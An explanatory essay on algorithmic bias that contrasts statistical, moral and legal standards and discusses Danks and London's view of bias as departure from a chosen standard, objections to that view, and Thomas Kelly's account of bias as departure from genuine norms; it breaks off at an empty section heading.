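# Why algorithmic bias depends on the chosen standard, and why no algorithm is unbiased by every standard

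## What it means to call an algorithm biased

Algorithmic bias is systematic skew in the output of a computer program, usually one that helps people make decisions about other people. Lenders use such programs to judge who will repay, hospitals use them in diagnosis, child-protection agencies use them to choose which families to investigate, and courts in many US states use them when setting bail. Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers who write about these programs do not all mean the same thing by "bias". Some mean a measurable deviation, which need not be bad, while others mean an injustice. Much of the disagreement over whether a particular program is biased comes from this difference.

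### How a predictive algorithm works

Fazelpour and Danks (2021) use one example throughout *Algorithmic bias*, a university that wants to predict which of its students will succeed. The university has a dataset that records, for each past student, some facts from the time of entry, such as school grades and financial aid, and a later outcome, such as whether the student graduated. A learning algorithm, which is a general-purpose statistical procedure, then searches for a rule that predicts the outcome well from those facts. Least squares, one of the simplest such procedures, picks the rule that minimizes the sum of the squared differences between predicted and recorded outcomes. The resulting rule is called the fitted model, and the university applies it to the same kinds of facts about a new student to predict that student's outcome.

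"Algorithm" can mean the learning procedure or the fitted model. Fazelpour and Danks observe that arguments about algorithmic bias are almost always about the model. Here, "algorithm" means the fitted model unless stated otherwise.

Someone also has to decide what counts as "success". It could be grades, salary after graduation, the prestige of the student's first employer or the respect of fellow students, and a model fitted to one of these may rank students quite differently from a model fitted to another.

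Some models return a yes or no. Many return a score between 0 and 1, which people read as a probability and turn into a decision by picking a threshold. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, explains how the right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the threshold that minimizes expected loss is 1/2. Now suppose a false alarm about a student dropping out is three times as bad as a miss. If the student's chance of dropping out is p, flagging them has an expected loss of 3(1 − p) and leaving them alone has an expected loss of p, so flagging is better only when p is above 3/4. The university has to decide whether the ratio should be three to one, because data can't settle that.

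The facts about a student may include race, sex, religion or disability. Computer scientists call a trait a sensitive attribute if law or morality restricts its use in decisions. *Classification* points out that whoever chooses the sensitive attributes also determines which groups will be compared. Categories that are too coarse can hide gaps within a group. For example, comparing men with women will not reveal a gap between older and younger women.

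### The neutral sense and the accusing sense

A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high every morning is biased in a neutral sense, which implies no wrongdoing. Its readings deviate systematically from a reference, in this case the person's true weight. A scale whose readings scatter a kilogram either side of the true weight is imprecise, but its errors cancel out over many mornings. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the same distinction between bias, which distorts a result systematically, and random error, which balances out on average. The JCGM's international vocabulary of measurement similarly defines measurement bias as an "estimate of a systematic measurement error".

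Calling a football referee biased for giving the close calls to a nephew's team is a complaint, because it implies that the referee did something wrong and that someone was worse off as a result. People arguing publicly about algorithms mostly use the word in this accusing sense, as do some reference works. Abeba Birhane's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines algorithmic bias as "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate performance or outcomes" based on race, gender or other attributes. The first three adjectives are condemnations, but "inaccurate" and "disparate" are only descriptions, so even this largely accusing definition includes some of the neutral sense.

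The same deviation can deserve the accusation of bias in one setting and not in another. Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice*, imagine a die weighted to land on six. A gambler who slips it into a game cheats the other players, who assume that every face is equally likely. Then they imagine a teacher who promises a class a better grade the more sixes it rolls, by any method, and the students build an identical die. Both dice depart from a fair die's one-in-six chance by the same amount, so they are equally biased in the neutral sense. Emory and Grossman attribute the cheating to the gambler's purpose and secrecy and to what the other players had agreed to, rather than to the die itself.

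(Engineers have another use again. In a neural network, a "bias" is one of the adjustable numbers inside the model, and it has nothing to do with either the scale or the referee.)

### Biased estimators that are more accurate

Statisticians have made the neutral sense exact. An estimator is a rule for turning data into a guess at an unknown quantity, such as the average income in a town. Its bias is its expected value minus the true value:

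bias = E[estimate] − true value

The expected value is the average of the guesses over all the samples that someone might have drawn. An estimator is unbiased if its bias is zero. That property is appealing, but people also want the guess to be close to the truth on the one sample they have. Statisticians usually measure this closeness by the expected squared error.

These two aims can come apart, and Rasmusen (2021), in *Understanding Shrinkage Estimators*, lays out the algebra. Split the error of a guess into two pieces: the distance from the guess to the estimator's own average, and the distance from that average to the truth. Add the pieces, square the sum and take the expected value. The cross term disappears, because the distance from the guess to the estimator's average is zero on average, and this remains:

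expected squared error = variance + bias²

So it can make sense to accept some bias in exchange for a larger drop in variance.

Suppose the true mean is 1 and the sample mean has a variance of 1. The sample mean is unbiased, so its expected squared error equals its variance, which is 1. Half the sample mean has an expected value of 0.5, so as an estimator it has a bias of −0.5. Its variance is a quarter of the original, or 0.25. Adding the squared bias, also 0.25, gives an expected squared error of 0.5. The biased estimator is therefore more accurate, with half the expected squared error of the unbiased one.

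| Estimator | Bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The sample mean | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Half the sample mean | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Always 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The rule in the bottom row returns 0 whatever the data are. On these numbers it does exactly as well as the sample mean.

The example favors halving because its true mean equals the standard deviation, which is when halving is the best possible scaling by Rasmusen's formula. Someone who knew this in advance would have little need to estimate the mean. If the true mean were 3, halving would give a bias of −1.5 and an expected squared error of 2.5, much worse than the 1 expected without halving. With a variance of 1, the halved estimator has the lower expected squared error only if the true mean is within about 1.73 of zero.

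Bias can reduce error even without a lucky guess about the truth. The James–Stein estimator is a way to estimate three or more unrelated means at once from normally distributed data with the same known variance. It shrinks the observations towards zero by an amount it computes from the observations themselves. Its total expected squared error is lower than that of the ordinary sample means, whatever the true means are.

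Course notes from the University of Washington add that people also want an estimator's answer not to depend on the unit of measurement. A rule that multiplies every temperature reading by 9/10 lacks this property. It turns 10 °C into 9 °C, but if the same reading is first converted to Fahrenheit, it turns 50 °F into 45 °F, which is about 7.2 °C. The sample mean gives the same temperature in either unit. Whether a small gain in accuracy justifies this inconsistency depends on what the estimate is for, and the notes leave that choice to the user.

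Accuracy and unbiasedness are both statistical standards, and they can conflict even when race, sex and fairness are not involved. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) notes that developers often deliberately choose a statistically biased procedure because it gives steadier results on small samples.

### Statistical, moral and legal standards

An algorithm is statistically biased when its estimates differ systematically from a statistical standard, which is a true value or distribution in a stated population. Because the standard depends on the population, a model that predicts student success without bias at one university may be biased at another.

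A moral standard is a norm about how people ought to treat one another or who ought to get what. For example, one moral standard is that a student's sex should not affect whether they are offered a place.

Schwartz and colleagues explain that US courts apply legal standards for two main forms of unlawful discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person less favourably because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but burdens one group more than others without adequate justification.

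An algorithm can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, a model's predictions might fit the historical record perfectly yet depend on a student's gender in a way that Fazelpour and Danks would call illegitimate.

### The measures of a predictive algorithm

Return to the university, and let the outcome be dropping out. Suppose the model gives each of 1,000 students one of two scores, 0.7 or 0.1, and the university flags everyone with a 0.7. To test the model, it does nothing for the flagged students until it has seen who leaves. (This matters. If it offered them help and the help worked, the flags would change the outcomes, and good predictions would look like bad ones.) These are invented counts:

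| | Dropped out | Stayed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged (score 0.7) | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Not flagged (score 0.1) | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Five quantities come out of the table.

- The base rate is the share of the group that has the outcome: 400 of 1,000, or 40%.
- The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags: 150 of the 600 who stayed, or 25%.
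- The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses: 50 of the 400 who dropped out, or 12.5%.
- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome: 350 of 500, or 70%.
- Calibration is a match between scores and frequencies: among people with a score of p, the share who have the outcome is p. Of the students with a 0.7, 70% dropped out, and of those with a 0.1, 10% did, so this model is calibrated.

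"Positive" in these names means that the outcome occurs or that the model predicts it, not that the outcome is good. In a model that predicts loan default, a false positive is a borrower who is predicted to default but repays.

The denominators are easy to mix up. The 150 students whom the model wrongly flagged are 25% of everyone who stayed, but 30% of everyone it flagged. *Classification* uses "false positive rate" for the first percentage, which is the standard usage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* uses the term for the second, so readers of both works can get different rates for the same model.

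Accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, is 80% here, but predicting that nobody will drop out would be 60% accurate. The rarer the outcome, the more accuracy overstates how useful a model is. *Classification* gives the example of a model that predicts no traffic fatality for anyone in the coming year, which would nearly always be right but wouldn't help identify who is in danger.

If the model gave every student a score of 0.4, it would be perfectly calibrated, since 40% of them drop out, but it would not help find the ones at risk. A calibrated score of 0.7 means that about 70% of the students with that score drop out, but it doesn't show with certainty whether a particular student will.

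Even within this single group, changing the threshold to lower one error rate can raise the other. If the university raised the threshold above 0.7, it would flag nobody, so the false positive rate would fall from 25% to zero and the false negative rate would rise from 12.5% to 100%.

With two groups there are two tables, and an analyst may ask for equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates, equal positive predictive values or calibration in every group. Someone who calls the model biased could mean that it fails one of these standards, or that it breaks a moral or legal rule that involves none of them. Danks and London hold that bias is always a departure from some standard, and that in some cases no algorithm can meet every standard that applies to it. Other writers dispute one claim or the other.

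## The view that bias is departure from a chosen standard

In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers David Danks and Alex John London wrote that they thought the public debate about biased algorithms confused several questions. One of their examples was software that predicts whether someone convicted of a crime will reoffend, which journalists had called racially biased. Such software might have a statistical, an ethical and a legal bias at once, each entering at a different point, so they thought "algorithmic bias" did not refer to a single thing. They proposed using "bias" in an older, neutral sense to mean "deviation from a standard".

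On this definition, "biased" works like "far away". Lyon is far away from Tokyo and close to Geneva, and the question of whether it is simply far away has no answer. Written out in full, a claim of bias is a relation with three places:

algorithm A is biased relative to standard S in use U

Danks and London make this point through examples rather than a formula. They keep the algorithm the same and change the standard or the use, and the verdict on whether it is biased changes. UNIDIR's *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2018 primer from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, uses the same definition. Fazelpour and Danks later added that the deviation must be systematic, which rules out one-off mistakes. They also allow it to occur in an algorithm's output, its performance or its impact. These can differ. For example, a model might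 give two groups the same average score but make more mistakes about one of them.

### One algorithm, several verdicts

Danks and London's first example doesn't involve an algorithm. When they wrote, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers in the US and 97% of speech and language pathologists. The gaps are still large. Data USA puts women at 14.1% of aerospace engineers in 2024, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Women-held roles driving majority of healthcare job growth* gives the jobs site Indeed's figure of 95% for speech-language pathologists. (The counts may use different methods, so they are a poor guide to the trend.)

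Both professions are statistically biased relative to the US population, which is about half women. Danks and London think a gap like this can be a sign of moral bias, as people often assume, but proves little by itself. Employers have a history of discriminating against women and no comparable history of discriminating against men, so the gap in engineering is better evidence of injustice than the gap in speech pathology. Men could still face unfair obstacles in speech pathology. Finding out would require a moral standard for how people ought to get jobs and facts about how they actually enter the profession.

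Their next example is a self-driving car that a company intends to sell across the US but trains only on the streets of Pittsburgh. The car may pick up local habits, such as Pittsburgh's well-known practice of letting the first driver waiting to turn left go ahead of oncoming traffic when the light turns green. It may have no statistical bias relative to how people drive in Pittsburgh, but the same car is biased relative to how people drive across the country. In this case the intended use determines the right standard, which is the national one because the company plans to sell the car nationwide.

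Developers might also skew the training data on purpose. Danks and London imagine an algorithm whose predictions will guide decisions about who gets healthcare, and so will affect the future population. If the present distribution of care is unjust, a model that reproduces it will help preserve it. Suppose that rural patients get 10% of specialist appointments and that a just share would be 20%. If the developers trained the model on data in which rural patients get 20%, it would be biased relative to the historical record but unbiased relative to the moral standard. If they used the unaltered record, the reverse would be true. Changing the data only helps if 20% really is the just share, which developers can't determine from the record.

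*Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) describes the same split in general terms. Some researchers measure how far a model's picture of the world is from the real world, and others measure how far it is from an ideal world. If a model predicts, in line with the statistics, that people from developing countries have less schooling than people from developed ones, it is unbiased by the first measure but biased by the second.

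Danks and London's last example is a car that has to distribute risk between its passengers and the people outside. Some people think that all lives count equally, so the car should minimize total casualties. Others think that the car may give its passengers extra weight. A car that protects its passengers first is morally biased by the first view and acceptable by the second. Danks and London conclude that someone will think the car biased whatever its designers choose. This doesn't quite follow, because people who merely permit extra weight for passengers need not object to a car that treats everyone alike. The conclusion holds only if some people think that passengers have a right to priority, as some surely do.

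They also consider a case in which the public would trust self-driving cars only if the cars put passengers first, and in which the cars would greatly reduce deaths on the road. Even someone who believes in counting all lives equally might then have an overall duty to build the biased car.

### Five ways for bias to enter

Danks and London also sort biases by source. Three of their five sources are technical: the training data, the algorithm's "focus" (which information it uses) and its processing (how it turns that information into output). The other two depend on people, who may use an algorithm in the wrong setting or misread its results.

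| Source of bias | Example | Standard breached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | A car meant for the whole US learns only from Pittsburgh | Statistical: driving patterns across the US |
| Focus | A model uses a variable that the law forbids, or leaves out one that would improve its predictions | Legal if it uses the forbidden variable, statistical if it leaves out the useful one |
| Processing | A module stops an autonomous weapon from firing near a protected historical site | Statistical: what the weapon would have done without the module |
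| Transfer to a new context | A rural clinic adopts a system built for a research hospital | Statistical, and also moral if the system allocates care as if the clinic had the hospital's resources |
| Interpretation | A surveillance system misreads a score for how closely to watch someone | Statistical, and possibly moral and legal |

The weapon in the third row is biased for a good reason: the module keeps it from violating a moral norm. Statistically biased estimators also belong in that row.

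UNIDIR gives an example for the last row. An algorithm estimates how uncertain it is about a person's identity, and the monitoring system that receives the number uses it as the probability that the person is a terrorist. The algorithm's own estimate may be perfectly correct. A milder mistake of the same kind is to read a prediction as advice. Taking advanced classes may predict that a student will do well, but Fazelpour and Danks point out that a university would be wrong to push every struggling student into them.

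Whether a problem comes from bad training data or a bad transfer depends on what the developers intended. An American self-driving car would perform terribly in the United Kingdom, where people drive on the left. Even if the software and the crashes were identical, the fault would lie in the transfer if the company built the car for American roads, and in the training data if it built the car for roads worldwide.

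Sorting biases this way helps developers correct them, because one bias can offset another. If developers know that their data overstate something by a certain amount, they can make the algorithm understate it by the same amount, just as someone whose bathroom scale reads two kilograms too high can subtract two. Developers must know the size of the error to do this, and UNIDIR warns that weapons developers rarely know in full how the training data differ from the battlefield.

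### Why a bare accusation is uninformative

Danks and London call the "bare accusation" that an algorithm is biased "uninformative". Someone who hears it doesn't learn which standard the algorithm departs from, how large the departure is, where it comes from or whether it is objectionable overall. They also can't tell what to do about it. The Pittsburgh car needs more data, a model that uses a forbidden variable may need less, and people who misread a score need to change how they read it.

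A claim of bias can be somewhat informative even if it doesn't name a standard. People usually say that a hiring program is biased *against women*, and the context suggests some standard of equal treatment. But the speaker could mean that the program selects fewer women, that it makes more mistakes about them, or that it takes their sex into account. A program could do any one of these without the others.

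Researchers leave gaps of this kind too. In *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, Ghosh and Wilson (2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI from four research venues over ten years and found that 155 of them (82%) gave no working definition of "bias". Those papers did contain mathematical or technical definitions, so most were probably not making bare accusations in Danks and London's sense. A formula for the difference between a model's scores for two groups does specify a standard, but Ghosh and Wilson also want authors to explain why a departure from that standard would be bad for anyone, which the formula does not show.

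Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, used software to sort the abstracts of 6,520 articles into topics by their vocabulary. They found that some research communities treat bias as a social and ethical problem and others treat it as a technical one. Some researchers introduce it deliberately, as a setting to tune. This method can't show how many authors named a standard, but the differences it found mean that a reader who moves between these communities can't tell from the word "bias" which standard is meant.

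Choi and colleagues tested how four language models portray the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and for each of their five tests they stated what an unbiased result would be. In one test, a model votes on 66 rejected draft resolutions as the representative of a given country, and the standard is how that country actually voted. If Britain voted against a draft and the model votes for it, Britain's score rises by one point. If Britain voted for a draft and the model votes against it, the score falls by one. Measured against the stated standards, the models generally made Britain, France and the US look too supportive across the five tests, and China and Russia too opposed.

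Because the standards are explicit, a reader can dispute them. In another test, the researchers take a resolution that passed, tell the model that one of the five countries vetoed it, and ask which one most likely did. None of the five voted against it, so Choi and colleagues count it as bias if the answers concentrate on one country. The models' answers concentrated on Russia. But Russia, counting the Soviet Union, has cast more vetoes than any other member, so a historian might well have guessed Russia too. The models are biased relative to an even spread of answers, but they may not be biased relative to the historical record of vetoes.

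Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, agree that "biased" means biased relative to some standard, but argue that there is no such standard for the general use of language models. An auditor can compare the decisions of a lender's model with a law or a benchmark. A chatbot that helps someone write a story makes no such decision, and the writer may want a distinctive voice. Murray-Rust and colleagues would therefore rather ask what position a model's output reflects. They accept that researchers can measure bias in limited tasks, such as which pronouns a model puts into a template.

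Danks and London could accept much of this. On their definition, it makes no sense to call the story biased if no standard applies to it. But someone could still propose a standard and defend it. The Security Council tests suggest that this is easier for some questions than for others. A simulated vote can be compared with the real one. Choi and colleagues also asked which country is the most "uncooperative", and because no record shows that, they built a substitute standard from voting behavior, which they call a "pseudo" unbiased status.

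Danks and London's second thesis is that sometimes no algorithm can meet every standard that applies. This is a stronger claim than the definition of bias as departure from a chosen standard. Their main example is a trait that helps to predict the outcome but that nobody ought to use. If they are right, "unbiased" without a named standard sometimes describes an algorithm that nobody could build.

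### Choosing what to optimize

Fazelpour and Danks reject the view that algorithms are neutral and only their users have values. On that view, an algorithm is like a hammer, which isn't biased even if someone uses it in a biased way. They argue that values also enter when an algorithm is built. First, someone who builds an algorithm to support a certain kind of decision has already judged that kind of decision worth making. Second, a learning algorithm looks for the model that does best on some measure, so whoever picks the measure decides what counts as doing well.

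A university that wants to predict which students will succeed might measure success by first-year grades and use the predictions to award places or financial aid. If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, this measure will hurt them more than second-year grades would. But if the university uses the same model to decide who gets extra support, the low predictions could work in those students' favor.

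Fazelpour and Danks also claim that even small differences in values lead to different models, because two different objectives for a learning algorithm will almost never produce the same model. In politics, by contrast, people with different priorities can sometimes agree on a policy that serves them all.

An invented case shows why. A model has to predict the final grades of 100 students and has no information that would tell them apart, so it gives them all the same prediction. Eighty of them will average 70 and the other twenty will average 40. Least squares picks the overall average, which is 64. Now suppose the university cares more about errors for the twenty, because they are the ones who need help, and multiplies their squared errors by a weight w. The best prediction becomes

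(80 × 70 + w × 20 × 40) / (80 + 20w)

If the weight w is 2, the prediction is 60. If w is 1.1, it is about 63.5. Any change in the weight changes the model.

Changing the weight doesn't always change what happens to the students. If the university offers tutoring to anyone with a predicted grade below 65, all three models lead to the same offers. If the cutoff is 62, only the model that predicts 60 leads to any offers. So people who disagree about values may be unable to agree on a model and still agree on every decision they would make with their preferred models.

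### The objection that algorithms are only mathematics

Some computer scientists object that an algorithm can't be biased. *The Technology of Outrage* (Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord, 2024) sets out the argument as a syllogism: algorithms are mathematical abstractions, mathematical abstractions cannot be biased, so algorithms cannot be biased. It quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who wrote in 2020 that machine-learning algorithms can no more be racist or sexist than the formula y = ax + b.

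Bridewell and colleagues then add another belief common among AI researchers, that people are algorithms. Together, these beliefs would imply that people cannot be biased, which is absurd. Bridewell and colleagues think much of the trouble comes from the word "bias". A general learning algorithm may have no social prejudice before it receives data, but it always has an *inductive bias*, a built-in restriction on the patterns it can find or a preference among them. For example, a procedure that fits only straight lines will get a curve wrong no matter how much data it has.

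The word "algorithm" is also ambiguous, as Stinson (2022) explains in *Fuck the Algorithm*. It can mean a bare set of mathematical operations, and Stinson grants that it is easy to ridicule the idea that these are biased. It can also mean a whole system in society, such as a police force's use of face recognition, which can obviously be biased. Computer scientists typically mean something in between, a set of rules for carrying out a specific task, and the dispute is about algorithms in this sense.

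Alphabetical order treats everyone equally when a conference uses it to divide people among registration desks, but it can disadvantage an ethnic group in other uses. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area used it to assign children to online classes, then took too long to hire teachers. The classes at the end of the alphabet got teachers last, so children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. A surname's first letter can be strongly linked to race. In Stinson's figures from the 2000 US census, 6.8% of Asian and Pacific Islander people had a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people.

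Defenders of algorithms often blame biased data, which may explain some cases but doesn't explain the one in Toronto. The school boards there had the children's names right, so the names contained no errors to fix. Biased data may explain a case from 2020, in which a program that sharpens blurry pictures turned a photo of Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that such systems are biased when their data are biased.

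Stinson also discusses k-means, a standard procedure for sorting data points into k groups. It places k centers so that the total squared distance from each point to its nearest center is as small as possible. Suppose a health service uses it to place two clinics on a long straight road, where 50 people live at kilometer 0, 50 at kilometer 10 and 5 at kilometer 25. The procedure puts one clinic at kilometer 0 and the other at about kilometer 11.4, so the five people at the far end have to travel 13.6 kilometers, while nobody else has to travel more than 1.4. The data and arithmetic are accurate, and no other placement gives a smaller total squared distance. But if the standard is that everyone should live within 10 kilometers of a clinic, the procedure fails the same small group every time. Stinson cites researchers who changed what k-means minimizes so that a small, distant group gets its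 own center.

The students whose slogan Stinson borrowed were protesting against a model that set their grades. The UK had cancelled its school-leaving exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, and officials used the model to bring the grades teachers gave into line with previous years' results. If a school had never had a student with the top grade, the model couldn't award one there, however good the student was. On average, grades fell at state schools in poor neighborhoods and rose at private schools. Stinson thinks the problem was in the model, because it tied students' grades closely to their school's past results when a grade should reflect individual achievement. The officials were aiming at a different standard, consistency with earlier years.

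Stinson treats where a bias is located and who is responsible for it as separate questions, so someone could agree that alphabetical order was biased in Toronto and still hold the school boards responsible for the delay. Domingos is right about y = ax + b, because a bare formula has not been put to any use and nobody has named a standard for it. If an insurer uses the formula to set prices, with x as the average income in a customer's neighborhood, we can name a standard and ask whether the formula is biased.

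### The objection that bias becomes a matter of opinion

If bias is always relative to a standard, and people can choose their standards, it may seem that a company could make its algorithm unbiased just by choosing a standard the algorithm meets.

But something can be relative without being a matter of opinion. Whether Lyon is far away depends on the starting point, yet the distance from Lyon to Tokyo is a fact. Once someone has fixed a clear standard and a use, whether an algorithm departs from that standard is also a fact. If the Pittsburgh car doesn't match the way people drive across the US, a company that believes it does is mistaken. The car may be unbiased relative to Pittsburgh, but that isn't the standard that matters to a customer in Texas.

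Relativism is the further claim that no standard is better than any other, except from somebody's point of view. Danks and London don't make that claim, and some of what they write is hard to reconcile with it. They refer to "the proper moral baseline" for judging a profession, and they think people who must choose among biased algorithms should look for the least bad one. Fazelpour and Danks likewise deny that the role of values makes algorithm design arbitrary. They think different models may be appropriate for different contexts, goals and constraints.

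A clearly stated standard can still be a poor one. *Relative Bias* (2025) proposes measuring a language model against the consensus of several other models. A model counts as relatively biased if its answers on some subject differ systematically from theirs. This can be checked, but if nine models share a mistake about a historical event and a tenth gets it right, the tenth is the biased one. The paper's stated aim is to detect differences from the other models, not to find out whether a model is inherently biased. The consensus may be a sensible standard for spotting an unusual model, but it is a bad one for learning whether models' answers are true.

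That argument relies on judging a standard by its purpose, which is harder with moral standards because people also disagree about their purposes. Defining bias as departure from a chosen standard doesn't resolve that disagreement. A moral relativist and someone who believes in a single true morality could both accept the definition. They would agree that the passenger-first car departs from the norm of counting all lives equally, but disagree about whether that norm has any authority beyond the people who accept it.

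The definition has also been criticized for covering too much. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, point out that if bias is any deviation from a standard, then every crime is a bias, because it deviates from the standard of legal behavior, and so is an athlete's failure to make the team. Fazelpour and Danks's requirement that the deviation be systematic would exclude a single burglary but not a lifetime of burglaries, which nobody would call a bias either. Waters and Honenberger prefer an account from the philosopher Thomas Kelly, who connects bias with genuine norms and broken symmetries. Danks and London could answer that they wanted to clear up disputes about algorithms in which people already use the word, not to capture everything it means in English. Even so, their definition provides no test for which departures deserve to be called biases, or which standards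 have any authority over a case.

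## Whether bias requires a genuine norm, or no norm at all

Danks and London's definition covers so much because it accepts any standard. The philosopher Thomas Kelly also defines bias as a departure from a standard, but he requires the standard to have real authority over the case. The philosophers Louise Antony and Gabbrielle Johnson leave standards out of the definition and identify bias by its role in reasoning. A program that learns from data might therefore be unbiased on Kelly's account, but it must be biased on Antony and Johnson's, because otherwise it couldn't learn.

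### Departure from a genuine norm

Kelly (2022) argues in *Bias* that objectionable biases are systematic departures from genuine norms or standards of correctness. The word "bias" comes from lawn bowls. Makers used to put lead in one side of each ball to make it curve, and this was the ball's "bias". Kelly thinks that many modern uses of the word keep the idea of something being pulled off its natural path in a certain direction.

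A 2023 Public Discourse review of the book explains "systematic" with the example of a criminal court, which ought to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Any court will sometimes fail because of faulty evidence or poor judgment. A court whose failures follow no pattern is fallible but unbiased, whereas if a judge assumes that defendants of a certain race are probably guilty, the failures are systematic and the court is biased. Kelly treats a person's bias as a disposition, so a judge could have this bias before trying anyone of that race.

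A norm is genuine if it really applies to the case, and a norm that people merely accept may not apply. The reviewer in Public Discourse imagines a mother at a swimming pool who can save only one of two drowning children, her own daughter or a stranger's son. She decides that the boy has better prospects, suppresses her preference for her daughter and saves him. Most people would think her callous. They would not think this of a lifeguard who made the same choice, because a lifeguard has a duty to protect all the swimmers impartially. The mother has no such duty, so saving her daughter would not have departed from any genuine norm.

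Danks and London's definition doesn't require the standard to be a genuine norm. Suppose a gang has a rule that members must lie to the police, and one member always tells the truth. Under Danks and London's definition, this member is biased relative to the gang's rule. On Kelly's account, the member isn't biased, because the rule has no authority over anyone.

Genuine norms can be moral, practical or epistemic (about what to believe). In *Varieties of Bias*, Johnson (2024) gives the example of Mary, who applies to study mathematics. An evaluator who ignores her excellent grades breaks the epistemic norm of believing what the evidence supports. One who won't consider her because he doesn't respect women breaks a moral norm.

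### Symmetry, and bias that is no fault

Nobody blames a bent coin for landing on one side more often than the other. According to a critical review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kelly handles such cases by distinguishing a pejorative sense of "bias", used as an accusation, from a neutral, non-pejorative sense. The coin is biased in the non-pejorative sense because it systematically departs from the standard of a fair coin.

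Kelly also thinks that typical biases of both kinds break a symmetry. A fair coin is equally likely to land on either face, and an unbiased admissions office gives equally qualified applicants equal chances whatever their race. The general requirement is to treat like cases alike. As the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out, this has to mean cases alike in relevant ways. A basketball team that hires the better players isn't biased against the worse ones. Symmetry doesn't settle which similarities are relevant, so somebody has to decide. If a university's model gives different predictions for two students with the same grades because one receives financial aid, it has broken a symmetry only if financial aid ought not to matter.

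Treating people alike doesn't guarantee treating them well. The football player Forrest Gregg said that his coach, Vince Lombardi, treated all the players the same, like dogs. Treating like cases differently isn't always wrong either. Johnson reports that Kelly argues we must sometimes do so, using the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey that starves halfway between two identical bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. If the donkey always went left, it would treat identical bales differently, but it wouldn't starve.

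### Why opponents call each other biased

On Kelly's account, people who disagree about whether something is biased may be disagreeing about whether there is a pattern, whether the norm is genuine, or whether anyone has broken it. For example, a program might rank university applicants by exam score and add ten points for those from poorly funded schools. One critic thinks places should go to the highest scorers, and calls the program biased against applicants who don't get the extra points. Another thinks places should reflect what applicants achieved with the opportunities they had, and would call the program biased without those points. The two critics may agree about every number in the program and disagree only about which norm is genuine.

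Kelly makes the stronger claim that in many disagreements we are rationally required to see our opponents as biased, even if we know nothing about how they reached their views. Public Discourse gives an analogy from the book, in which a religious student believes the doctrines of his own faith but refuses to say that people with incompatible beliefs are mistaken. Kelly calls this position unstable, because if the student's beliefs are true, the incompatible ones are false. Similarly, if I think I am right about a series of political questions and you always end up to the left of me, I have to think that something pulls you to the left of the truth. The argument needs a series of disagreements in the same direction, because from a single disagreement I can only conclude that one of us made a mistake.

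This would also help to explain why people notice bias in others more readily than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. In Johnson's summary, people compare their own conduct with norms they already accept and usually find that they comply, but when they judge other people by the same norms, they find that others fall short. In the talk *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, Kelly claims that even God could not have made us good at detecting our own biases by introspection. The philosopher Daniel Greco raised possibilities that seemed to conflict with Kelly's claims about introspection. Kelly replied in *In Defense of Bias* (2025) that his claims are consistent with those possibilities, but accepted that the credibility of some of them depends on further empirical research.

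Kelly thinks that even when both sides can make the same accusation of bias, a person who is in fact unbiased is generally in a stronger position to hold firm, and he defended this again in *Bias Defended* (2024). The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects with a story about a man who has an inborn sense of direction but no evidence of it. His friends blindfold him, spin him around and ask him to point north. They do this ten times without telling him the results, and he is right every time. The reviewer thinks that, although the man is reliable, he is no more rational in believing he is pointing north than somebody who guesses correctly. Similarly, a company that happened to judge its algorithm by the right norm would be right about whether the algorithm is biased, but it might have no better reasons than its critics.

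### When morality or rationality requires bias

Suppose terrorists threaten to murder a basketball referee's family unless he fixes the deciding game of the finals. According to Public Discourse, morality and reason require him to fix it, but he is still biased in the pejorative sense. He deliberately breaks the norm of impartiality, even though he has a very good reason to do so.

Kelly also claims that rationality can require bias, and that people can be biased because of their social environment even if their minds work perfectly. An invented case shows how both could be true. A woman's only source of news reports every crime by an immigrant and few crimes by anyone else, and she has no reason to suspect this. If she believes what her evidence supports, she will consistently overestimate how much crime immigrants commit. She could avoid the error only by believing something her evidence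 doesn't support, which would be irrational.

In both cases two norms conflict, and a person who obeys one departs from the other. This bears on Danks and London's claim that sometimes no algorithm can meet every standard that applies. If two genuine norms conflict over a kind of decision that an algorithm makes thousands of times, an algorithm that always obeys one norm systematically departs from the other, so it is biased in Kelly's sense. It may still be the right algorithm to build if obeying the first norm matters more.

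Someone could avoid this result by counting only departures from the norm that takes priority as bias. Then the threatened referee would not be biased, because protecting his family takes priority. That is hard to believe, because he is calling fouls that didn't happen.

### Bias as a way to choose among conclusions

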